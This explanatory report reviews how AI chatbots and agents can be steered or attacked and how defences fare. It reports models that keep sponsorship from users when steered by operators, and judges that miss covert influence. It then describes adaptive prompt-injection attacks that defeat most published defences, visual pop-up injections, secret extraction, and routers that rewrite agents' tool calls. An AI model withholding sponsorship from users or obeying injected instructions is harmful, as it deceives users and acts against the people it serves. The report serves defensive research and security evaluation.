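The flight experiments partly test OpenAI's rules from the outside, though Wu and colleagues did not design them for this purpose. When GPT-5.1 mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 81% to 99% of cases, although the operator had asked it only to favour sponsors. An operator could therefore get undisclosed advertising without telling the model to hide anything. Wu and colleagues note that this could break US rules on deceptive advertising, whatever the provider's policy.

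A model can reject some of an operator's wishes and still keep users uninformed. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted payday lenders and rarely described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it left out the sponsorship in at least 95% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so the results may not apply to the models operators use now.

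### Whether users and auditors can detect steering

Rules against hidden agendas are hard to enforce if nobody notices the agenda. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed bias and commercial agendas when the wording made them apparent, but often accepted flattery or excessive detail as normal chatbot behaviour. Some noticed the manipulation and preferred it anyway because it was comforting or convenient. Manipulation is harder to notice in real use, because users have no neutral reply for comparison.

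A drop in general quality is unlikely to alert them either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that prompting a chatbot to include advertisements reduced its scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks.

Auditors can examine many more replies by using another model as a judge. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well this works for ten kinds of covert influence, including undisclosed advertising, political slant, false claims of expertise and unsafe code. They instructed two small models to produce such replies, without changing the models' weights, and created a dataset in which half the replies contained steering. The judges received each question and reply. Some were told which kind of influence to look for, some were given definitions of all ten kinds, and others were told only to look for manipulation.

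| Judge | Knew the kind of influence | Had all ten definitions | General instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% missed, 10% false alarms | 9% missed, 29% false alarms | 20% missed, 19% false alarms |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% missed, 11% false alarms | 18% missed, 21% false alarms | 27% missed, 10% false alarms |
| o3 | 22% missed, 10% false alarms | 33% missed, 13% false alarms | 52% missed, 3% false alarms |

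Miss rates are percentages of steered replies, and false-alarm rates are percentages of ordinary replies. Given only a general instruction, Claude Opus 4 missed 2% of steered replies but flagged 66% of ordinary ones. Newer models and reasoning models did not consistently do better.

These error rates become a bigger problem when steering is rare. If π is the share of replies that contain steering, the share of flagged replies that really contain it is

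Precision(π) = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

where TPR is the share of steered replies that the judge catches and FPR is its false-alarm rate. With GPT-5.4's rates under the general instruction, precision is 88% when half of all replies are steered. But suppose an auditor checks 10,000 replies and only 100 are steered. The judge catches 73 of those and wrongly flags 990 others, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. A prompt like PARASITE's, which changes the answers to a few chosen questions, would produce very few steered replies in a random sample.

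Srivastav and colleagues regard their test as a best case for detection, because the steering was overt and each exchange was a single question and reply. Real steering could be subtler or build up over a conversation. However, some detections counted as false alarms may have been correct, since a reply could contain a second kind of influence that the label did not cover. The judges also saw only the exchange. An auditor who suspects a particular kind of steering can ask targeted questions, and one with access to the application can read its system prompt.

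Reading the system prompt would reveal an instruction to favour certain airlines, but it may not reveal a malicious prompt designed to pass inspection. Pham and Le found that GPT-5 and several other filters each flagged fewer than 7% of PARASITE's prompts, while GPT-5 flagged about 81% of a rival method's garbled prompts. Having another model rewrite the poisoned prompts did not reliably stop the attack. On two-option questions, a thorough paraphrase reduced Qwen2.5 7B's agreement with the attacker's answers only from 73.0 to 64.3. On open questions, the same paraphrasing cut the model's score on ordinary questions from 41.6 to 22.8. An operator who rewrote every downloaded prompt as a precaution could therefore make the prompts much less useful without removing the attack.

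## Tests of defences against injected instructions

The provider of a commercial model controls its training. An operator who builds on the model usually cannot change it, but controls the software around it, including the wording of the prompt, the checks on incoming and outgoing text, and the tools the model may call. Developers have proposed defences against injected instructions at all of these points, and many reported attack success rates near zero at publication. Attackers who could revise their attempts have since defeated most of the defences that rely on the model recognising or resisting an injection. Limits enforced by ordinary code have done better so far, but they have faced weaker attacks and sometimes stop the application from doing its job.

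### Where each defence acts

Suppose the shop's assistant can issue refunds as well as look up orders, and a courier's note in a delivery record contains an instruction to refund a stranger's order. The easiest defence is to change the prompt. The wrapper can mark which text the model should trust (*spotlighting*), repeat the customer's request after the note (*prompt sandwiching*), or warn the model not to obey anything in the note. These are all instructions too, so they work only if the model follows them instead of the note.

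A *detector* is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads the note before the assistant does and blocks it if it looks like an injection. PromptGuard and PIGuard work this way. Other detectors check whether the note has changed a model's behaviour. DataSentinel gives a model a secret and checks how the note affects what the model does with the secret. MELON runs a hidden second copy of the task and compares what the two copies do.

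Providers can also train the model to ignore injected instructions. StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune a model on examples that contain injections. Instruction-hierarchy training and separate embeddings for data are also meant to make the model ignore injections.

An *output filter* is ordinary code that checks a reply before the user receives it. For example, the shop's server could block any reply that contains a string from the system prompt. The filter works the same way whether a clever attack or a mistake caused the leak.

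The remaining defences limit what the model can do once someone has fooled it. Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. In the shop, a rule could allow refunds only on the signed-in customer's own orders. Ordinary code checks the calls, but a language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them during the task.

In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a short program before it reads any outside data, and an interpreter runs that program. The courier's note can supply a delivery date but cannot add a refund to the program. The interpreter also tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these tags before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the system. If a sandbox permits email, an injected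 instruction can still cause private data to be sent in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message based on the data's source.

Security engineers have used checks of this kind since the 1970s, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The program that performs them, called a *reference monitor*, has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for someone to verify.

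### One attempt and a hundred attempts

A fixed test usually tries each attack on its list only once, but persistence alone can defeat a defence that looks strong. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 10% for 10 attempts, about 63% for 100, and over 99% for 500. Anyone who can open the shop's chat window for free can make 100 attempts.

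Repeated attack attempts are not independent in practice. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, from tests with the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, probably because some test cases were much harder to attack than others. Even so, an operator who saw only the one-attempt figure would badly underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

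An adaptive attacker also learns from failures, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed than the first. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an AI attacker see a model's earlier responses and change its approach between rounds. The attack success rate across their 21 scenarios was 0% to 1% in the first round, so a single-round test would have shown almost no vulnerability.

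### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known adaptive test is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. For each, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and gave it a large computing budget. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

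Researchers added spotlighting and prompt sandwiching separately to an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling bank payments and workplace messages. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers, who found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

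Detectors and training did little better. Narisetty and colleagues list attack success rates above 90% against the detectors PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 96% against MetaSecAlign. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates are not comparable between defences, because they tested each one on the benchmarks its developers had used. They wanted to know whether a defence could withstand a well-resourced attacker at all, which is the usual standard in computer security, and did not try to measure how much effort an attack takes. A defence that fails this standard can still stop careless or hurried attackers.

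### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same AgentDojo tasks, using two small open-weight models. With each defence scored by the attack that worked best against it, the average attack success rate on Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

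The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected task.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | User's task done under adaptive attack | User's task done with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 29.1% | 28.3% | 62.1% | 57.7% |
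| Sandwiching | Prompt | 17.1% | 16.3% | 65.0% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 10.3% | 27.9% | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 23.4% | 27.9% | 66.3% | 57.7% |
| MELON | Detector | 3.9% | 20.8% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | Training | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

The defences that did best against fixed attacks generally weakened the most under adaptive attack. PIGuard stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but under adaptive attack the agent did no better with it than without any defence. The two prompt defences worked about as well against adaptive attacks as against fixed ones, though spotlighting had offered little protection to begin with.

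These comparisons are rough. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose because the model was vulnerable on them. The adaptive attacks also don't seem to have been very strong, since on average they did no better than the fixed attacks against the undefended model. MetaSecAlign's 12.5% is therefore weak evidence that it is robust, especially as Nasr and colleagues broke it 96% of the time. The studies differ in other ways too, but a gap that wide suggests that how much an adaptive test reveals depends on how good its attacks are.

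The same caution applies to RETA, which is He and colleagues' own defence. It trains the model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from what the user asked for. In the team's own tests, the most effective attack against RETA succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%), and under adaptive attack the agent finished the user's task less often with RETA than with MetaSecAlign.

### Detectors and false alarms

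Nearly all the pages an agent reads are harmless, so even a detector with a low rate of false alarms can interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Chen and colleagues measured false alarms with BrowseSafe++, their collection of web pages with and without injections. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model they tested as a detector, wrongly flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on the page's format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 3.8% to 4.8% of them but missed more attacks.

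They also trained a small detector, which flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages and was more accurate overall than any of the general-purpose models. Then they put the detector in front of an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and let an attacker revise each injection up to 64 times.

| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
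| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Agent finishes the user's task when there is no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of pages containing the original injections, so a test limited to those injections would have made it look highly effective. It mainly delayed a persistent attacker, which may still be useful if the operator can detect repeated attempts and block the attacker. It also blocked 6.9% of harmless pages. If these errors were independent, an agent that read ten harmless pages would have about an even chance of having at least one blocked.

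Attacks are even harder to detect if the visible text contains nothing suspicious. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons led to the attacker's site or downloaded a file. They counted an attack as successful if, before any defence raised an alarm, the agent downloaded the file, typed something into a false login page or granted a permission.

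The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. One kind saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Without a defence, the fixed pop-ups worked 92.0% of the time on the screenshot agent and 89.3% on the other. Most defences made little difference even to these fixed attacks. The main exception was SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, which reduced the rates to 24.3% and 15.9%. When the attacker could revise each page over up to ten rounds, the rates against SnapGuard rose to 78.3% and 80.6%. Averaged over ten defence configurations for the screenshot agent and eleven for the other, these adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time.

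Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack, but it also raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups with the screenshot agent and 76.7% with the other agent. The success rates before retraining were those for the fixed pages, so this result doesn't show whether the retrained detector could stop attacks revised to evade it. So many false alarms would also make an agent hard to use on the many sites that show visitors a pop-up when they arrive.

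### How far current models resist on their own

Models have become much better at resisting familiar attacks without any added software. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which attacks carried over from a public Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The rate is also below 1% for some Claude models. People wrote these attacks against other models, so the figures do not show how well the new models resist attacks developed directly against them.

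Chen and colleagues tested seven models in that way. For each of 1,024 browsing tasks, the attacker started with an injection from the BrowseSafe++ collection and had up to 64 attempts. An attack counted as successful if any attempt reached its goal. Some goals only required the agent to give a different answer, while others required it to change something, for example by sending a message.

| Model | Original injection | After revision | Goals that change an answer | Goals that change something else |
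|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The fixed results were a poor guide to the adaptive ones, so an operator who chose a model from the first column of percentages could easily choose badly. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 were about equally resistant to the original injections, but the revised attacks succeeded on 65% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 5 was more vulnerable than either model to the original injections but much less vulnerable to the revised ones.

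On every model, attackers found it easier to change the agent's answer than to make it act. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Providers may have put more effort into preventing harmful actions, or an unexpected action may be easier for a model to recognise as suspicious than a slanted answer. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested newer models in November 2026 with a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the injected goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, so a model could not resist the attack just by refusing actions that look dangerous. In one scenario, the user booked a tutoring session and the injected goal was to record a blood-pressure reading.

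The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt by agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the test.

| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

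Gemini 4 Argon resisted injected instructions much better than the earlier Gemini models in the test, but attacks still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. The result depended heavily on which model the attacking agents ran on. When they ran on one of the three Gemini Flash models, no attack succeeded in any of the 100 scenarios during the first 150 attempts. A resistance score can therefore go out of date even if the tested model stays the same, because attackers can switch to a better model.

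The researchers turned off Google's safety classifiers and its defences outside the model, so these figures describe the models alone, not Google's products. Agents might also resist a dangerous request more firmly than a harmless one. In a separate test on AgentDojo, the team left the outside defences on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and their attacker succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The tasks, the attacker and the number of attempts all differed between the two tests, so comparing them cannot show how much the outside defences contributed. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on training alone.

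### Checking replies in ordinary code

An output filter does not rely on the model to resist injected instructions. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested one in April 2026 as part of a study of secrets in system prompts, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets, including a login token and a database ID. They tested nine configurations: no defence, each of six defences alone, all six together, and all except the output filter. The attacker, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, made ten attempts per round and used the replies to plan the next round.

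Each reply received a score from 0 to 1. A secret that appeared in full added 0.30, the chatbot's name added 0.10, and each long phrase copied from the system prompt added 0.05. After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had reached the maximum score. But when the attacks continued, scores reached 0.9 or more against every single defence except the output filter. Screening of the user's messages failed in round 39, explicit warnings in round 49, delimiters in round 84, numbered priorities in round 247 and sandwiching in round 277. Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a short test would have given little warning.

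The two configurations with an output filter scored zero throughout. Deep and colleagues ran each of them three times, with 5,000 attacks per run. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the scoring checked for much the same thing. The filter blocked any reply containing strings from the system prompt, and the score counted secrets and phrases copied from it. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret could have passed the filter and still scored zero. The researchers acknowledge this, and also saw attacks that gathered information from how the chatbot refused, without the secret appearing in a reply. The test does show that a simple filter reliably stops exact copies, which are much of the danger when the secret is a password.

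The configuration with every defence except the filter also did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.10, which is too low to include a complete secret. Several imperfect defences together therefore protected the secrets from direct copying for 500 rounds, though in only one run. Deep and colleagues nevertheless argue that operators should enforce security in application code and keep secrets out of prompts. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, but their advice matches that of Zoppi Serpa and colleagues after the Nevan audit.

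### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Defences that control tools and data have some of the lowest reported attack success rates. According to their developers' figures, collected by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced the success rate of indirect injections on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and CaMeL allowed no successful attacks of the kind it was designed to stop. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

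Most of these results come from fixed attacks, against which spotlighting and MetaSecAlign had also looked strong. Progent also reports adaptive attacks on the model that writes its rules, with success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test in June 2026 with a weaker agent, Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and wrote an attack meant to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action. The table shows averages over three runs.

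| Application | Attack succeeds: no defence | Attack succeeds: Progent, fixed attack | Attack succeeds: Progent, adaptive attack | User's task done: no defence | User's task done: Progent, fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

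The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one, whereas adaptive attacks did better against the twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. But it was much weaker than the attacks in that study. The researchers who tested Progent wrote a single template by hand with its design in mind, and did not use a search to improve it after failures. They suspect that the gentler wording, meant to get past the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, part of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% came from the agent ignoring the attack rather than Progent blocking it.

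An attack success rate does not show whether the model refused an injected instruction or the surrounding software stopped the action. Han (2026) makes this point about agent tests in general in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* and proposes recording which of the two occurred. In Progent's case, if the agent itself resists most attacks, a more persuasive attack could leave the rules as the only protection, and this test would provide little evidence of how well the rules work.

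The defence's drawbacks are clearer. Progent made no difference to how often the agent finished banking tasks, but it cut the completion rate by more than half in Slack and by about half in the workspace application. No attack on the workspace application had succeeded even without Progent, so there it blocked useful work without preventing any successful attacks. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Some of this may be because a small model wrote the rules, whereas Progent's developers used GPT-4o.

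Published evidence does not yet establish that limits outside the model hold up better under attack, though there are good reasons to expect it. An attacker who has fooled the agent must still reach the goal through actions the rules permit, and ordinary code enforces those rules however the injected text is worded. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops security tools based on this approach, describe their result as one small data point. They say they did not test an attack optimised with access to the model's weights or an attack that uses only permitted actions.

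The rules also have to be right. In the shop, a rule that lets the assistant refund only the signed-in customer's orders would block the refund to a stranger, but that customer could still talk the assistant into refunding a parcel that arrived safely. Systems that track where data came from depend on correct labels, and most of them label everything the user enters as trusted, including a hostile email pasted into the chat. CaMeL's developers also showed that their system could leak information indirectly, for example through the errors it produces.

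Like separate embeddings, these systems have trouble when the next action depends on outside text, such as when an agent should add a meeting to the calendar if someone requests one by email. CaMeL and similar systems can require the user's approval for the action, but people who see many approval prompts may start accepting them without reading them.

### Protecting a secret and keeping a chatbot on its task

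Controls on tool calls cannot stop an injection that only changes what the model writes. If a false statement in a courier's note leads the assistant to tell a customer that their parcel is lost, there is no tool call to block. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such cases from its aims. Chen and colleagues found that answers were easier to change than actions on all seven models, so the best-supported defences do not cover the kind of attack to which models are more vulnerable.

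Output filters check answers, but they work only if someone can state in advance what a bad answer contains. This is easy for a password, because the operator knows the exact string and a program can search every reply for it.

Nobody can write a similar list for a restaurant's chatbot that customers are using to write code. An off-topic reply might be a program, a poem, a translation or an essay, and none of these contains a forbidden string. The chatbot can produce them without tools, so a rule has no action to block. The operator would have to use another model to judge whether each reply is about food, and that model could block relevant replies, allow off-topic ones, and become a target for adaptive attacks itself.

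The operator can still limit the losses without judging the replies. Capping the length of answers and the number of messages per account would inconvenience few people ordering lunch, but would make the chatbot far less attractive as a free coding service. These limits work only if the server can tell accounts apart, and a proxy that spreads its requests over many accounts would weaken them. They also protect only the restaurant's budget. Its customers need different controls if a hostile router handles their messages.

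## Measurements of routers that read and rewrite model traffic

A restaurant that reaches its chatbot's model through a router depends on the router's operator to pass messages on unchanged, because every router can read and alter its traffic. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu et al., April 2026) was the first systematic attempt to find out how many routers do so. The researchers used 428 routers as a customer would and recorded what happened to their commands and to secrets they had planted.

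### How the researchers tested 428 routers

Researchers bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops hosted on Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how the researchers registered an account with each router and connected the router to a coding agent in a sandbox. The agent worked on custom tasks and tasks from a public benchmark, which led the models to request ordinary actions such as running commands and installing software packages. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and monitored for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

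Liu and colleagues counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call to contain an attacker-controlled command or package. A router that secretly used a cheaper model would not have counted.

To measure theft, the researchers sent *canary credentials* through the routers. These were working keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, which nobody else had a legitimate reason to use, so any later use of a key meant someone had taken it. The researchers also planted the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50 of Ethereum.

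| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a condition | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers that hid their behaviour are among the eight free ones that injected code. The injection rate was 2.0% for free routers and 3.6% for paid ones, but one case among 28 paid routers is too few to show that either kind is worse. The absence of credential theft among the paid routers is also weak evidence, because a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time even if paid routers misused AWS keys as often as free ones did.

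The theft figures are probably too low, because the researchers could detect a stolen key only when someone used it. A router that copied a key and stored it without using it would have looked honest. When a stolen key was used, the router under test was not necessarily the thief, because it may have passed the key to a dishonest router further along the chain.

Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were based on two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues did not test enterprise or invitation-only services, or well-known routers such as OpenRouter. Their percentages describe a cheap, loosely supervised part of the market, so they can't be assumed to hold for a company's own gateway.

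### Routers that behave well at first

Two of the routers hid their tampering. One passed commands on unchanged until the customer had used it for a while, and the other altered commands only in certain kinds of sessions. A customer who tried either briefly could easily have concluded that it was safe.

Short tests can miss an injecting router even if it is not designed to evade detection. If a router altered one command in 1,000 at random, a test of 100 commands would miss it about 90% of the time, and a test of 1,000 about 37% of the time. A router that injects only under a hidden condition is harder to detect, because a longer test does not help unless it happens to meet the condition. Liu and colleagues concede that their tests had this weakness, so other routers in the sample may have had conditions that the tests never met. Nine is therefore best read as a minimum for the number of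 injecting routers in the sample.

### A leaked key and a set of decoys

A router's customers can be exposed even if its operator is honest. Liu and colleagues ran two more studies of how traffic ends up with strangers.

In one test, researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in at least one session the researchers could see several different credentials. They could not always tell whether a router operator had reused the key, an unrelated person had, or it had passed through a longer chain of relays. In each case, the people whose requests ran on the key exposed their work to the researchers who owned it.

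In the other study, the researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses. People then began using them as working links in relay chains, sending about 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic through them. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 credentials. According to Crosley, the researchers kept only summary data and scrambled fingerprints of what they saw.

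In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking the user for approval. A malicious operator in the researchers' position would have had little need to disguise an altered command, since it would have run immediately. These users were, probably unknowingly, using insecure relays, so the percentage may not hold for Codex users in general.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

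Companies can avoid unknown operators by running a router themselves, but they still have to trust its software. Many companies run LiteLLM, an open-source router, on their own servers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports more than 240 million downloads of LiteLLM from one distribution site.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the first appeared at 10:39 UTC. The malicious code searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a server unrelated to the project. Customers who used the official packaged version of the proxy were not affected, because it specified exact versions of its components.

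In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran whenever the project built its software and that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's build system had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, so it ran a malicious one. The scanner shared an environment with the rest of the build, so it could read the long-lived credentials stored there for publishing releases. The attackers then used those credentials. According to LiteLLM, they seem to have bypassed the project's release process and uploaded the packages directly.

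Help Net Security instead blames dependency confusion, in which a build system installs an attacker's public package in place of a private one with the same name, and Crosley notes that the router study does too. The project's explanation is better supported because its engineers had access to their own build system and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. But Dholakia and Jaff call their account their present understanding, and BoostSecurity's outside analysis, *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, treats the exact machine and route as unconfirmed.

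The sources also differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a separate count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. That is about 1,000 downloads a minute, against about 780 in PyPI's figures, so the totals differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. Neither total measures the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times.

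Some reports also attribute too much of the damage to LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records of 2,188 organisations whose data the wider campaign may have exposed. For 95% of them, the exposure began before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed, which points to the earlier attack on Trivy. SOCRadar sells security services and worked from a partial reconstruction of the stolen data, but the dates are hard to explain if the breach started at LiteLLM.

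Liu and colleagues cite the compromise as an example of large-scale tool-call injection, since attackers who control a router's software can rewrite every command that passes through it. The project's own account describes stolen credentials but does not mention rewritten commands. The incident shows that attackers can take over a widely used router, but it isn't evidence that they altered any model's answers.

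After the attack, LiteLLM moved its build steps into isolated environments and added stronger checks before each release. But Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Contained* that attackers were behind another malicious release, version 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. Ordinary bugs can expose the same secrets. In August, the project disclosed a flaw that let any authenticated user of a LiteLLM proxy make it send the company's provider keys to a server the user chose.

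PyPI advises programmers to pin the versions of the packages they install and to wait a few days before accepting new releases. A three-day delay would have avoided both March packages, but it would also delay urgent security fixes unless the programmer exempted them.

### Why defences against prompt injection do not help

Most defences against injected instructions concern what the model reads or obeys, but a router can change the model's output after it is generated. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to install a library for drawing charts. The model returns the right command, but the router replaces the library's name with that of a lookalike package an attacker has published. Detecting or resisting injected instructions would not prevent this, because the model's input contained nothing hostile. The altered command has the correct format and may arrive with the model's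 accurate explanation of the original command.

Rules that ordinary code enforces on the programmer's computer are more useful, because they check the command that arrives. But systems such as CaMeL and Progent rely on a model to write the plan or the rules. If that model's answers pass through the same router, a dishonest operator could alter either one before the code enforces it.

Liu and colleagues built a router to test four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with 1,000 requests per attack type for each agent. By default, none of the four checked whether the answer was the one the provider had sent. Altered commands arrived in a valid form every time, and altered package names 99.6% of the time. These results show only that the agents accepted the format. A request for the user's permission could still have stopped a command from running.

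*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* traces how altered responses affect agents' actions. It tested four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) against 400 hand-written malicious changes. Without added controls, the agents' defence success rate was 0%. A list of permitted actions helped, as did having another model review each response, but neither fully solved the problem. The review is also much less useful if the reviewing model is reached through the same router.

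### Three controls on the client's side

Liu and colleagues tested three controls that a customer can add without help from the router or the provider. A *policy gate* blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. *Anomaly screening* scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as a risky command or an unusually random-looking argument. A *transparency log* keeps a permanent record of each request and response, along with the router's address.

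| Control | Altered commands | Altered package names | Injection under a hidden condition | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Not applicable |

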